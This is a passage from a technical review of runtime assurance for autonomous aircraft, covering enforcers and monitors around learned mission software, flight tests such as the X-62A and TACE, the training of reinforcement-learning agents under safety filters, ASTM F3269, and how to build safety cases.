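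They rejected a single "mother of all" monitor because several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. That is a strong argument for keeping each monitor simple, but it shifts the difficulty to choosing between them. Despite its name, the Moral Compass just picks the largest of several ratings. People make the moral decisions beforehand when they write the "rules of behaviour", including when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the vehicle. The request it picks may still be unsafe in other respects. If it picks the terrain monitor's request at the ridge, the drone still climbs towards the other aircraft unless the requested manoeuvre already takes traffic into account.

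EVAA adds an integrity manager and a second switch to the usual runtime assurance design. The manager checks the health of the system and the consistency of its data. The switch handles any loss of integrity, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. This design is more ambitious than that of Auto GCAS, which does nothing when a supporting subsystem has failed. Hook and Skoog name a test aircraft, the HQ-90, a drone with a wingspan of under 15 feet and an endurance of 12 hours, but give no flight results. The record of Auto GCAS supports EVAA's terrain monitor much more than EVAA's method of choosing between monitors.

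### ICAROUS

Another NASA architecture, ICAROUS, gives more of the work to a planner. Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, describe its second version, in which separate programs exchange messages over a shared software bus:

- One program monitors geofences, both those the drone must stay inside and those it must stay out of.
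- Another monitors traffic and calculates which directions, speeds and altitudes would keep the drone clear of it.
- A path planner finds new routes around geofences and traffic, and detects departures from the flight plan.
- A decision maker collects the warnings and calls for a response.

Each warning includes a severity, the time left before the violation and the point of no return, so the decision maker can sort conflicts by both severity and urgency. It ignores the mission software while it resolves conflicts.

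Balachandran and colleagues distinguish tactical from strategic resolutions. A tactical resolution is a simple manoeuvre that is guaranteed to prevent one conflict. They acknowledge that it does not predict later conflicts and may not resolve other simultaneous ones, which is what goes wrong at the ridge. A strategic resolution is a path that can take several constraints into account. If the map showed the ridge as a closed area and the planner started early enough, the planner could find the turn that neither enforcer searched for.

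The flight tests took place at NASA's Langley Research Center. In one test, the testers marked two street intersections as no-fly zones and gave the drone waypoints that led through them. ICAROUS detected both conflicts and routed the drone around the intersections. In other tests, it kept the drone away from stationary and moving vehicles, using a protected cylinder with a radius of 12 metres. The drone and the other vehicles broadcast their positions to each other, and the testers kept them at different altitudes for safety.

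These flights tested geofencing and traffic avoidance separately, so they provide no evidence about conflicts between the two. Most of the core algorithms have machine-checked proofs, but proving the geofence and traffic programs correct individually does not prove that a drone running both will behave correctly. ICAROUS also had no battery monitor at that stage. Each new hazard needs its own monitor and a matching way to resolve it.

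For most vehicles, a combination is probably best. A planner that considers all the constraints should act early, so that last-moment enforcers rarely conflict. A fixed order of priority, short enough to test in full, should settle the conflicts that remain.

### Giving control back

Auto GCAS can return control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, because the pilot has usually noticed what happened. A learned planner, however, may not react to an intervention. If its next waypoint is inside a closed area, it will turn back towards that area when it regains control, and the enforcer will have to intervene again.

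A stricter condition for returning control than for taking it prevents rapid switching, but not this slower cycle. If each attempt takes two minutes, a drone with half an hour of spare fuel could use all of it on 15 attempts. The enforcer can count its interventions and keep control after, for example, the third in ten minutes. It can also report which constraint it enforced, so the mission software can plan a different route. The mission software should always replan from the aircraft's current position before it regains control, because its old commands were for a path the aircraft has left.

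Having several enforcers makes rapid switching more likely, since they can alternate with one another as well as with the primary controller. A ground-avoidance enforcer might make the aircraft climb until the terrain is clear and then release control. A traffic-avoidance enforcer might then make it descend until the ground-avoidance enforcer acts again. ICAROUS avoids one form of this switching by resuming the mission only when all conflicts are resolved. A designer can also require the aircraft to complete any recovery it starts, unless a more serious hazard appears.

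### Safety for a vehicle that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft can circle only while its fuel lasts, so its safe condition is a sequence of actions with deadlines. It circles while it has fuel to spare, leaves for a landing site while it can still reach one, and makes a forced landing if that fails.

An engine failure brings all the deadlines forward. From 1,500 metres, an aircraft that glides 12 metres for every metre of height it loses can reach places up to 18 kilometres away in still air. Gliding at 40 metres per second into a 10-metre-per-second headwind, it can reach only 13.5 kilometres. Nagarajan and colleagues consider forced landing a well-researched problem. They cite methods that calculate which sites an aircraft can reach in the wind, and others that estimate the risk to people at each site from data such as mobile-phone activity. An enforcer that uses such a method has to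 keep its list of reachable sites up to date throughout the flight, because if it starts choosing a site only after the engine stops, the aircraft loses height in the meantime.

### Who may override

The F-16's pilot can override Auto GCAS, which is sensible because the pilot may see that the terrain map is wrong. The student in 2016 used a milder form of control when he pulled harder than the system and increased the clearance. An enforcer can safely accept extra input that increases the safety margin from anybody, provided it does not break another constraint, such as the limit on load factor.

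On an unmanned vehicle, the mission autonomy should have no override, since an enforcer cannot constrain untrusted software that can switch it off. A remote operator may need one, but usually has less information than a pilot and receives it late. Whether an override is justified also depends on the constraint. An operator with permission to enter a closed area has information that the geofence unit lacks, but an operator who wants to fly below the terrain limit is probably mistaken. It therefore seems best to let operators suspend particular constraints for a set time, with a record of who did so, rather than give them a single switch for all enforcement.

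### Losing the control link

A drone that loses its radio link also loses this human override. Most drones then follow a procedure that the operator chose before take-off. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an approach in which the drone tries to regain the link by climbing or returning to the last waypoint where the link worked.

The operator can predict these responses, but other pilots in the area may not know that the drone has lost its link, so a sudden climb could surprise them. The climb could also break an altitude limit. Commands from the lost-link procedure should therefore pass through the same enforcers as those from the mission software.

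Nagarajan and colleagues argue that losing contact with the operator should not be critical for a highly autonomous drone. But the drone still needs a link to whoever supplies weather reports and airspace closures, unless its own sensors can replace them. The drone delivering parts to an offshore wind farm also needs a link to ask permission to enter, so without one it should wait outside and then go home. An automatic return also makes a military drone vulnerable, because an enemy could end the mission just by jamming the link.

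### When turning back is dangerous

Returning home is the usual response to many faults, but it is not always the safest. For example, a cargo drone is flying at an airspeed of 50 metres per second with a tailwind of 10. It is 300 kilometres from home and 200 from its destination, and has fuel for two more hours. It can reach the destination in 56 minutes. Flying home against the wind would take 125 minutes, so it would run out of fuel 12 kilometres short. The drone passed the last point from which it could return two minutes ago, so a stored instruction to return home that was correct until then would now make it crash.

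Weather can close the route behind an aircraft in the same way. A military drone may have come through a gap in the enemy's air defences that has since closed. A ground vehicle that turns round on a narrow road may block the convoy behind it.

Nagarajan and colleagues find that today's contingency procedures respond to each fault with a fixed rule and do not necessarily weigh the mission against the survival of the aircraft. They propose software that generates several plans and compares them. For example, if two plans achieved the same goals, the software would choose the one with an extra landing site within reach. They have not yet flown such a system.

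Software that weighs goals in this way would be complicated, and future versions might well be learned, so it belongs with the mission autonomy rather than in the enforcer. The enforcer can apply the simpler fuel rule that an approved landing site must always be within reach. The cargo drone could then fly past its last point of return only after confirming that its destination, or another site ahead, was open. If the destination closed later, the enforcer would send the drone to whichever approved site it could still reach, even if that site was further from home.

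## Training and flight-testing learned autonomy behind an enforcer

An enforcer can be useful long before the mission software is ready for service. The fuel rule that keeps a cargo drone within reach of a landing site, for example, works just as well when the planner it supervises is an unfinished prototype. Much of the evidence that new software is safe can only come from flying it. An enforcer lets a test team fly the software before it has that evidence, provided the team can show that the enforcer and its fallback can handle whatever the software does.

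Livermore and Leonard (2020), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, a handbook for US Air Force testers, call the result a "sandbox". Testers can push the software until it fails, which is sometimes the best way to find out where it works, and they can fly new versions sooner. If the aircraft has an open architecture, they can also reuse a proven enforcer with any autonomy software that fits the interface. Livermore and Leonard acknowledge that the line between safe and unsafe is often hard to draw in advance, and that more complicated scenarios need a more capable fallback.

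### How the X-62A protects itself

For more than two decades, the Air Force Test Pilot School has used the X-62A VISTA, the two-seat F-16 that carried the Guardrails filter, to imitate other aircraft. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that an upgrade gave the aircraft a Lockheed Martin computer system that can host autonomy software from different organisations. The engineers did not change the aircraft's older protection, a set of automatic "safety trips".

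The trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The system switches controllers as Simplex does, but its last backup is a person. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The limits therefore have to leave room for a slow recovery.

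The safety pilot can also disconnect the software by hand, for any reason. Gray said that with both protections in place, every test flight of the learned software was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

The automatic trips and the pilot probably guard against different dangers. Livermore and Leonard describe the trips as envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft in controlled flight. The public accounts do not list the 200 limits or mention distance from another aircraft. In a dogfight, separation may well have depended on the software's training, the test rules and the pilots in both aircraft.

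*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. An enforcer would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence, safety trips would limit its manoeuvres, and a safety pilot could take control at any time.

These layers have to act in the right order. If the pilot always steps in first, the test never shows whether the enforcer works. The enforcer also has to act early enough for the pilot to recover if it fails. If two aircraft are closing at 50 metres per second and the pilot needs three seconds to notice a failure and react, the enforcer has to act at least 150 metres before the pilot's last chance to recover.

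### The dogfights of 2023

According to AFRL, learned software flew the X-62A against simulated opponents in December 2022 while keeping within real airspace boundaries. The first dogfight against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, a safety pilot who waited until then to correct a mistake would have had about 1.1 seconds.

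The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, averaging about 4,800 lines per flight. This is good evidence of the practical benefit, since a team could hardly have kept up that pace if it had to verify every change as thoroughly as ordinary flight software is verified.

Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This does not cover the other flights or the automatic trips, which could have disconnected the software even if the pilots never did. The dogfights therefore show that the combination of software, limits, rules and pilots worked, but not how safe the software would have been on its own.

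### Later flights and the VENOM F-16s

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes a later X-62A project, Have Remy, in which the company used billions of simulated missions to train software to evade missiles. Students at the school then flew the software through more than 100 test points. The engineers could recreate its behaviour in simulation and send a corrected version to the aircraft within hours. The company gives no count of trips or pilot takeovers.

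In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The software found and locked onto the target itself using live infrared data, whereas people had locked onto the target in the earlier dogfights while the software flew. The software could now misread the image and chase the wrong aircraft. Trips that monitor the aircraft's own motion would still work if that happened, but they could not detect the mistake.

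A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put software from an outside supplier on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set. This is probably the X-62A test closest to an enforcer for replaceable mission software, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for the rules.

The VENOM programme has modified several ordinary F-16s so that learned software can fly them, whereas the X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that the modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 and that software first controlled one in July, after months of ground tests. An added automatic throttle lets the software control thrust, which Auto GCAS cannot do.

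DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged and lets the pilot move between human and AI control with one switch. Neither account mentions automatic limits like the X-62A's. The F-16's standard flight controls presumably still apply their own limits, but it is unclear whether anything except the pilot would disconnect the learned software. DARPA plans to test several AI-flown aircraft together, which will give each pilot more to watch.

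### TACE, a watchdog for test ranges

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), an enforcer specifically for testing. Thuloweit (2019) explains in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* that TACE sits between the autonomy computer and the autopilot. Its "watchdog" program takes over if the autonomy software breaks a constraint the test team set. TACE also sends the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy software.

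In the laboratory's patent, *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016), the watchdog has its own navigation equipment, as NASA's Safeguard does, and its own radio link to the test staff.

TACE can also add simulated objects to what the software perceives. Livermore and Leonard give the example of a real drone flying towards a simulated aircraft. The software has to avoid the aircraft as if it were real, but a mistake cannot cause a collision. The drone's sensors need a separate test, because the simulation supplies the aircraft's position without using them.

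The laboratory demonstrated TACE at Aberdeen Proving Ground in 2014 and 2015 and at the Atlantic Test Range in 2016 (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017). In February 2019, a team at Edwards Air Force Base flew TACE for three days on the Lynx, a small hand-launched drone, and showed that it could redirect the aircraft (Mobility Engineering, *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System*). That July, the team flew it on a jet-powered model about 12 feet long and capable of about 250 knots (Casem, *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*). A later flight at Eglin Air Force Base showed the safeguards working on another unmanned aircraft (Sandboxx, *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*).

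These tests are good evidence that one watchdog design can work on very different vehicles, though its settings have to change for each vehicle. At a bank angle of 45 degrees, the turn radius is about 40 metres for a drone flying at 20 metres per second and about 1.7 kilometres for a jet at 250 knots. The published accounts omit how often TACE took over, how often it did so needlessly, and how close the aircraft came to their limits.

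### Training with the enforcer or adding it later

Developers train much of this software with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. They can add the enforcer after training or keep it active throughout.

Adding the enforcer after training is simpler, and is sometimes the only option because the software already exists. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the X-62A in which an enforcer around a trained neural network kept the aircraft within its limits. But software trained without an enforcer has never had its commands overridden, and may respond badly when they are.

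Training with the enforcer avoids this and also prevents crashes during training, which is essential if the training uses real hardware. But the software may learn to rely on the enforcer. If an enforcer always brakes a vehicle 50 metres from a boundary, the vehicle brakes there whether the software commands braking or full acceleration. Both commands earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the software that accelerating there is dangerous.

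### The ablation study

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system at a time to show what each part contributes. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 programs, or agents, in 88 configurations with ten random seeds each. They had found that earlier studies often gave the agents with safety methods an easier task, and that most of the claimed improvements disappeared in a fair comparison.

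The agents had three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright for 200 time steps, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit fell as it got closer, and was about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

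Hamilton and colleagues compared switches with filters, and safe sets computed in advance with ones found by simulation. They also used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns from the actions that its current policy chooses, while SAC explores more widely. They then tested every trained agent 100 times with the enforcer on and 100 times with it off. For two-dimensional docking with PPO and a switch that used a precomputed safe set, the averages were:

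| Training | Docked, enforcer on | Docked, enforcer off | Steps overruled, enforcer on | Steps over a speed limit, enforcer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 of 451 | 132 of 261 |
| No enforcer, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 of 763 | 1.1 of 759 |
| Enforcer, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 | 155 of 230 |
| Enforcer, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 of 710 | 1.2 of 703 |
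| Enforcer, learning from corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 371 of 371 | 18 of 18 |

The penalty made the largest difference to safety. Agents that trained with the enforcer but no penalty docked almost as often with it off as with it on, so by success rate alone they did not depend on it. But with it off, they sped for two-thirds of the flight. The enforcer had given them no reason to slow down, though it did not cause the speeding, since agents trained with neither an enforcer nor a penalty also sped about half the time.

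In the last row, the learning algorithm recorded the enforcer's command in place of the agent's own. This did not teach the agents to behave safely, and the enforcer had to overrule them at every step. The same method also failed on the pendulum with PPO, where the agents lasted all 200 steps with the enforcer on but an average of 65 with it off.

Agents' dependence on the enforcer was clearer when the enforcer was a switch that simulated its backup manoeuvre. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained without a penalty succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the enforcer and 34 per cent without it. For agents trained with a penalty, the drop was smaller, from 73 to 46 per cent. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty did about equally well either way, at 89 and 92 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with an enforcer always carries a risk of dependence,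 and that the random seed partly determines whether it develops.

Overall, they found that penalizing violations without an enforcer was the most reliable way to train. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend using an enforcer and penalizing the agent when it intervenes. Switches with precomputed safe sets worked best, probably because they intervene late and leave the agent more room to explore.

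PPO benefited more from the enforcer than SAC did, but the docking results are weak evidence for this. In the two-dimensional task with the precomputed switch, no group of SAC agents docked more than 6 per cent of the time, and the reward values had been chosen to suit PPO. The simulations also gave every agent exact information about its state, which real vehicles never have.

### Newer evidence

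None of the 2025 or 2026 studies described here repeats the whole experiment, but several test parts of it on other tasks. The clearest case of dependence on a filter is in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), where three simulated agents had to move among four obstacles. After the filter was removed, agents trained with SAC collided in 98.3 per cent of runs and those trained with IQL, another learning method, in 8 per cent. With 16 agents, both groups collided in every run. Training the agents further to imitate a filtered controller eliminated collisions in the original task and reduced them to between 2 and 13 per cent with 16 agents. Extra training can therefore partly remove the dependence, but it works less well in situations unlike those in training.

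Other results support training with the enforcer if it will stay on in service. *FAITH* (2026) found that software not trained through the filter performed worse, because it had not adapted to being corrected, and was also slightly less safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in service so that robots learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the enforcer and its penalty together made control worse on two of three tasks, including a simulated quadrotor, but the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

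*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that training under a suitable filter need not reduce the software's eventual performance. This is consistent with the evidence of dependence on the filter, because the proof concerns the software and filter together, and the pair can perform perfectly even if the software would crash alone.

Some dependence on the enforcer may be acceptable if it will always be on, but the vehicle is then less protected. If the software speeds whenever it can, the enforcer is the only protection, whereas software that is usually safe by itself provides a second. Dependence also makes modules harder to replace. A network that learned to turn 60 metres from a boundary will work well behind an enforcer that acts at 50 metres, but an enforcer that acts at 91 metres will overrule it on every approach. A supplier who wants to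 sell the same software for several vehicles should therefore train it with a range of enforcer settings.

For most vehicles, it is sensible to train the software with the enforcer active and a penalty for interventions, and then test it in simulation without the enforcer.

### What a test team should record

The easiest measure is the number of interventions per flight hour. The team should count automatic interventions separately from the pilot's and record which constraint triggered each automatic one. It should also count how often the vehicle approached a limit, because ten hours of flight in the middle of an empty range may produce no interventions even with poor software.

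To find missed and unnecessary interventions, the team has to replay the flight with better data and a more accurate model than the enforcer had. The enforcer missed an intervention if it did nothing when the vehicle left its safe set, even if no accident followed. An intervention was unnecessary if the software would have kept the vehicle in that set without it, which the team can estimate by simulating what the software would have done next.

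Suppose software flies for 100 hours and the enforcer intervenes 12 times. The replay shows that three interventions were needed and nine were unnecessary, and that the enforcer missed one other dangerous situation. The enforcer caught only three of the four dangerous situations, even though its rate of 0.12 interventions per hour looks good.

The smallest margin reached can reveal a problem before the vehicle breaks a rule. The vehicle in the earlier example, which starts braking 91 metres from a boundary, should stop about 41 metres short of it in good conditions. If it stops only 5 metres short on a dry, level surface, it has broken no rule, but the brakes, sensors or delay must be much worse than the designer thought. The team should measure this distance with equipment that the enforcer does not use.

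The team should record how often the software breaks each constraint and how often it completes its task when the enforcer is disabled in simulation. Both measures are necessary because software can complete its task while breaking a constraint, as did the docking agents that succeeded 83 per cent of the time while speeding for most of the flight.

A low intervention rate may mean that the software is good, that the tests were easy, or that the enforcer is failing to detect danger. Penalties in training make the last possibility harder to notice, because the software learns to avoid only what the monitor detects. If the monitor's map is missing a radio mast, the software receives no penalty for flying at the mast in training, and the enforcer does not intervene when it does so in the test.

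The X-62A's 21 flights are also too few to show that pilots would rarely use their switch. Even if the pilots had never used it, that would have ruled out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates of use above about 13 per cent per flight, and only if the software had stayed the same throughout.

The team therefore also needs to test the enforcer with software designed to break each limit, first in simulation and then in flight with wide margins. In these tests, the team wants a high intervention rate.

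## Building the safety case and keeping it valid when software is replaced

Tests with deliberately bad software show that an enforcer works in the situations tested. But an owner who wants to fly over a town needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for that use. If the mission software is replaceable, the argument should depend on it as little as possible, so that most of the case remains valid when the owner installs a new version.

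### From hazard to evidence

Suppose the mission autonomy of a surveillance drone sends its orders to the flight autonomy through an enforcer. For one hazard, the argument might go like this:

1. Safety engineers identify the hazard and rate its severity. The mission autonomy could order the drone into the ground near people, which they rate as catastrophic.
2. They turn the hazard into a constraint, such as "stay at least 50 metres above the terrain", and assign it to the enforcer.
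3. They verify the enforcer as rigorously as the hazard demands, including its monitor, its backup controller and the data that both use.
4. They show that the mission autonomy cannot defeat the enforcer by bypassing it, changing its data or taking its processor time. Partitions or separate computers provide much of this evidence.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues say the enforcer must be verified to the same assurance level that the untrusted software would have needed without it. For example, if that software could cause a catastrophe and would have needed level A, the enforcer needs level A. This still reduces the verification work because the enforcer is smaller, and verifying 5,000 lines of code to level A is far easier than verifying 500,000.

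Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) examined this saving in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, using a case study funded by NASA and the FAA. They worked through the certification of a hypothetical vertical take-off passenger aircraft in two ways. The first used conventional methods throughout. The second gave the aircraft's highly automated control software a low assurance level and put a high-assurance monitor, switch and backup around it. They concluded that the second approach had advantages and was equally safe, and that the key task was defining the boundary the monitor watches.

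Their backup was a less automated control mode for a highly trained pilot. But they expected operators to move to minimally trained pilots over time. The backup would then be inadequate, and the safety case would fail even though nobody had changed any software.

### ASTM F3269-21

ASTM International's standard F3269 is a template for enforcers on aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls its two editions the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The 2017 edition dealt with the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers aircraft systems in general, so a designer can also apply it to an engine controller or to software that combines sensor readings. A standards catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as the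 published version in June 2026.

The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function". Four trusted components surround it:

- The input manager rejects data outside a plausible range and checks whether independent measurements are consistent with each other.
- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function or a backup should be in control.
- The switch passes on the output of exactly one of them at a time. (A blend such as the one Guardrails used would therefore probably have to count as a backup.)
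- One or more recovery functions serve as backup controllers.

The designer sets an outer limit, which the vehicle must never cross, and an inner threshold that triggers a recovery. For the braking vehicle in the earlier example, the outer limit is the boundary and the threshold is 91 metres before it. Under the standard, crossing the outer limit is a failure of the enforcer system, whatever the primary controller did.

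Most of the mandatory requirements specify what each component must do. For example, a recovery function may accept only data that the input manager has checked. The other nine apply to the designer. The designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands, and make sure that the system detects and handles failures of the trusted components. The designer must also work out where the enforcer has coverage, and use it only there:

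coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one backup can keep the vehicle safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. If a pull-up works only above 60 metres per second and the terrain map includes only one county, the enforcer covers only flight over that county above that speed. The designer has to extend the coverage or forbid flight outside it. However, the formula pools all the monitors, so an area with a geofence but no terrain data could count as covered. Calculating coverage separately for each hazard is safer.

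The standard allows several enforcers on one aircraft only if they do not compete to control the same output. The separate ground and traffic units that failed at the ridge would break this rule, because both commanded the drone's flight path. They would have to become two monitors in one system, with an arbitrator to choose between them. ASTM requires the arbitrator but lets the designer decide how it chooses, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues ask for more research on arbitration.

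The standard only recommends some important measures, including partitioning, avoiding rapid switching and setting an acceptable false-alarm rate. It also recommends against using an enforcer to make up for a badly designed primary controller, and leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes. A designer complies by writing requirements based on the standard into the aircraft's specification and verifying them there. A buyer can therefore learn from a claim of compliance how the supplier organised the enforcer, but not how large its margins are or how well the supplier isolated it.

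The appendices are not mandatory, but they show how widely the template applies. One describes a ground-avoidance system in which the pilot is the untrusted function. In another, contributed by an FAA software specialist, an enforcer limits an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, and the pilot is a second backup. A third covers a neural-network controller that its developers flew on an experimental aircraft with a human safety pilot. The fourth describes a German cargo drone whose enforcer ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence, to keep it from reaching a populated area. The last covers timing. The examples with human backups are less useful for a drone out of radio contact, because no person can take over.

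The 2021 edition is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after initial certification with as few changes as possible to the approval.

### What regulators accept

That aim depends on a regulator's agreement. In the 2021 text, ASTM acknowledged that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. FAA staff helped write the standard, but that does not mean the FAA accepts it. It is unclear whether the FAA or its European counterpart, EASA, now accepts F3269-21 as sufficient for learned mission software.

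Industry and regulators have also been working on assurance for the learned component itself. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes draft guidance from EASA and a standard that a joint committee of the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE is developing. These call for evidence that the training data represent the intended operating conditions and that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, thought progress was already possible for networks that are simple or whose failure would do little harm. He expected large vision networks to remain difficult to assure at the highest levels, and listed runtime assurance as one of several tools.

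The US Air Force approves the airworthiness of its own aircraft, so F3269 does not bind it the way a civil regulation binds an airline. But suppliers have begun to use the standard. Shield AI (2025) describes a planned enforcer that would comply with F3269-21 and combine several monitors around its Hivemind mission software. In an August test on a remote-control aircraft, Hivemind planned waypoints and headings that led into simulated terrain, and the ground-avoidance software intervened in time. A safety case needs tests like this, but one company's account of one intervention is weak evidence. Shield AI writes both the mission software and the enforcer, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

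### Contracts between modules

An argument about a whole vehicle is easier to maintain if each module has an assume-guarantee contract. The contract specifies what the module's output will be, provided that its inputs meet stated conditions. For the braking vehicle, the contracts might be:

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Clear reception from enough satellites | Position error of at most 5 m, in readings at most 150 ms old |
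| Data bus | No more than 500 messages a second | Delivery within 10 ms |
| Enforcer | The navigation and data bus guarantees | A braking order within 130 ms if the vehicle is inside the trigger distance |
| Brakes | A braking order, and a vehicle within its weight limit | At least 3.2 m/s² within 200 ms |

An engineer then checks that every assumption follows from another module's guarantee or from a condition on how people use the vehicle, and that the guarantees together imply that the vehicle stays inside the boundary. If the owner buys a navigation unit with an error of 8 metres, the check fails because the enforcer's assumption no longer follows from the unit's guarantee. Moving the trigger from 91 to 94 metres makes the check pass again, without anyone having to re-examine the brakes.

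The mission software has no row in the table because the argument should not rely on it working correctly. But it can still break the assumption about the data bus by sending thousands of messages a second, so the designer needs hardware that limits how much of the bus the software can use.

A contract's guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true, so it helps to monitor the assumptions as well. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), HRL Laboratories built a monitor that measures how far a vehicle's behavior departs from its mathematical model, and demonstrated its tools on a military off-road vehicle.

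### The Collins demonstrations

Collins Aerospace used contracts in the same DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Its first demonstration was an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the aircraft steers accordingly. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the same distance without the network:

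- One uses satellite navigation and is the preferred source.
- Another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and takes over if satellite navigation is missing or less accurate.
- The last uses inertial measurements when neither of the others is available. It starts from their best estimate.

A selector picks the monitor with the most confident estimate, and a contingency manager orders normal speed, a slowdown or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs meet them.

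The engineers described the whole architecture in AADL, a language for modelling a system's hardware and software. The AGREE tool checked the contracts in that model, and the Resolute tool built the safety case from it. *Resolute* (2014) explains that the tool ties the terms of the argument to the model and flags design changes that might invalidate part of the case, which is very useful to an owner who replaces modules. But the tool can flag only what the model contains. If new mission software makes the vehicle turn more steeply and the model does not include bank angles, the tool will not flag the change.

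To test the monitors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors detected the resulting errors and slowed or stopped the aircraft. Collins published videos of these runs, which show that the design can contain a bad network but can't be used to estimate how often it would fail to do so. DARPA also reported tests on a small Boeing aircraft with tools from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT. The aircraft steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera, though DARPA's programme manager said that important work remained before the technology could be deployed.

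In the next demonstration, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route to avoid a mid-air collision. The enforcer predicted both routes and the other aircraft's path, then chose between them. The tests included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The enforcer's guarantee depended on assumptions about how the other aircraft would behave.

Cofer also reports a mathematical analysis of the collision-avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft within 2,750 metres flying in the same direction, but also showed that it does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Analysis can reveal a dangerous fault that testers might miss, but somebody still has to correct or contain the network.

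Cofer raised the main difficulty with this approach in 2020, when he asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because satellite navigation provides the distance to the centreline without using images, but no comparable measurement exists for recognising a lawful target.

### How shared causes change the failure rate

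The safety case usually also needs an estimate of how often a dangerous command will get past the enforcer. Suppose the primary controller issues a dangerous command once per 100 hours, and the enforcer misses one in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous command gets through once per 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of dangerous commands have a cause that also disables the enforcer, such as a radio mast missing from a map that both use. The combined rate is

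λ [c + (1 − c)p]

where λ is the rate of dangerous commands, c the fraction with a shared cause, and p the chance that the enforcer fails for any other reason.

| Case | A dangerous command gets through |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | Once per 100,000 hours |
| 1% shared | Once per 9,100 hours |
| 1% shared, with an enforcer ten times more reliable | Once per 9,900 hours |
| 0.1% shared, with the original enforcer | Once per 50,000 hours |

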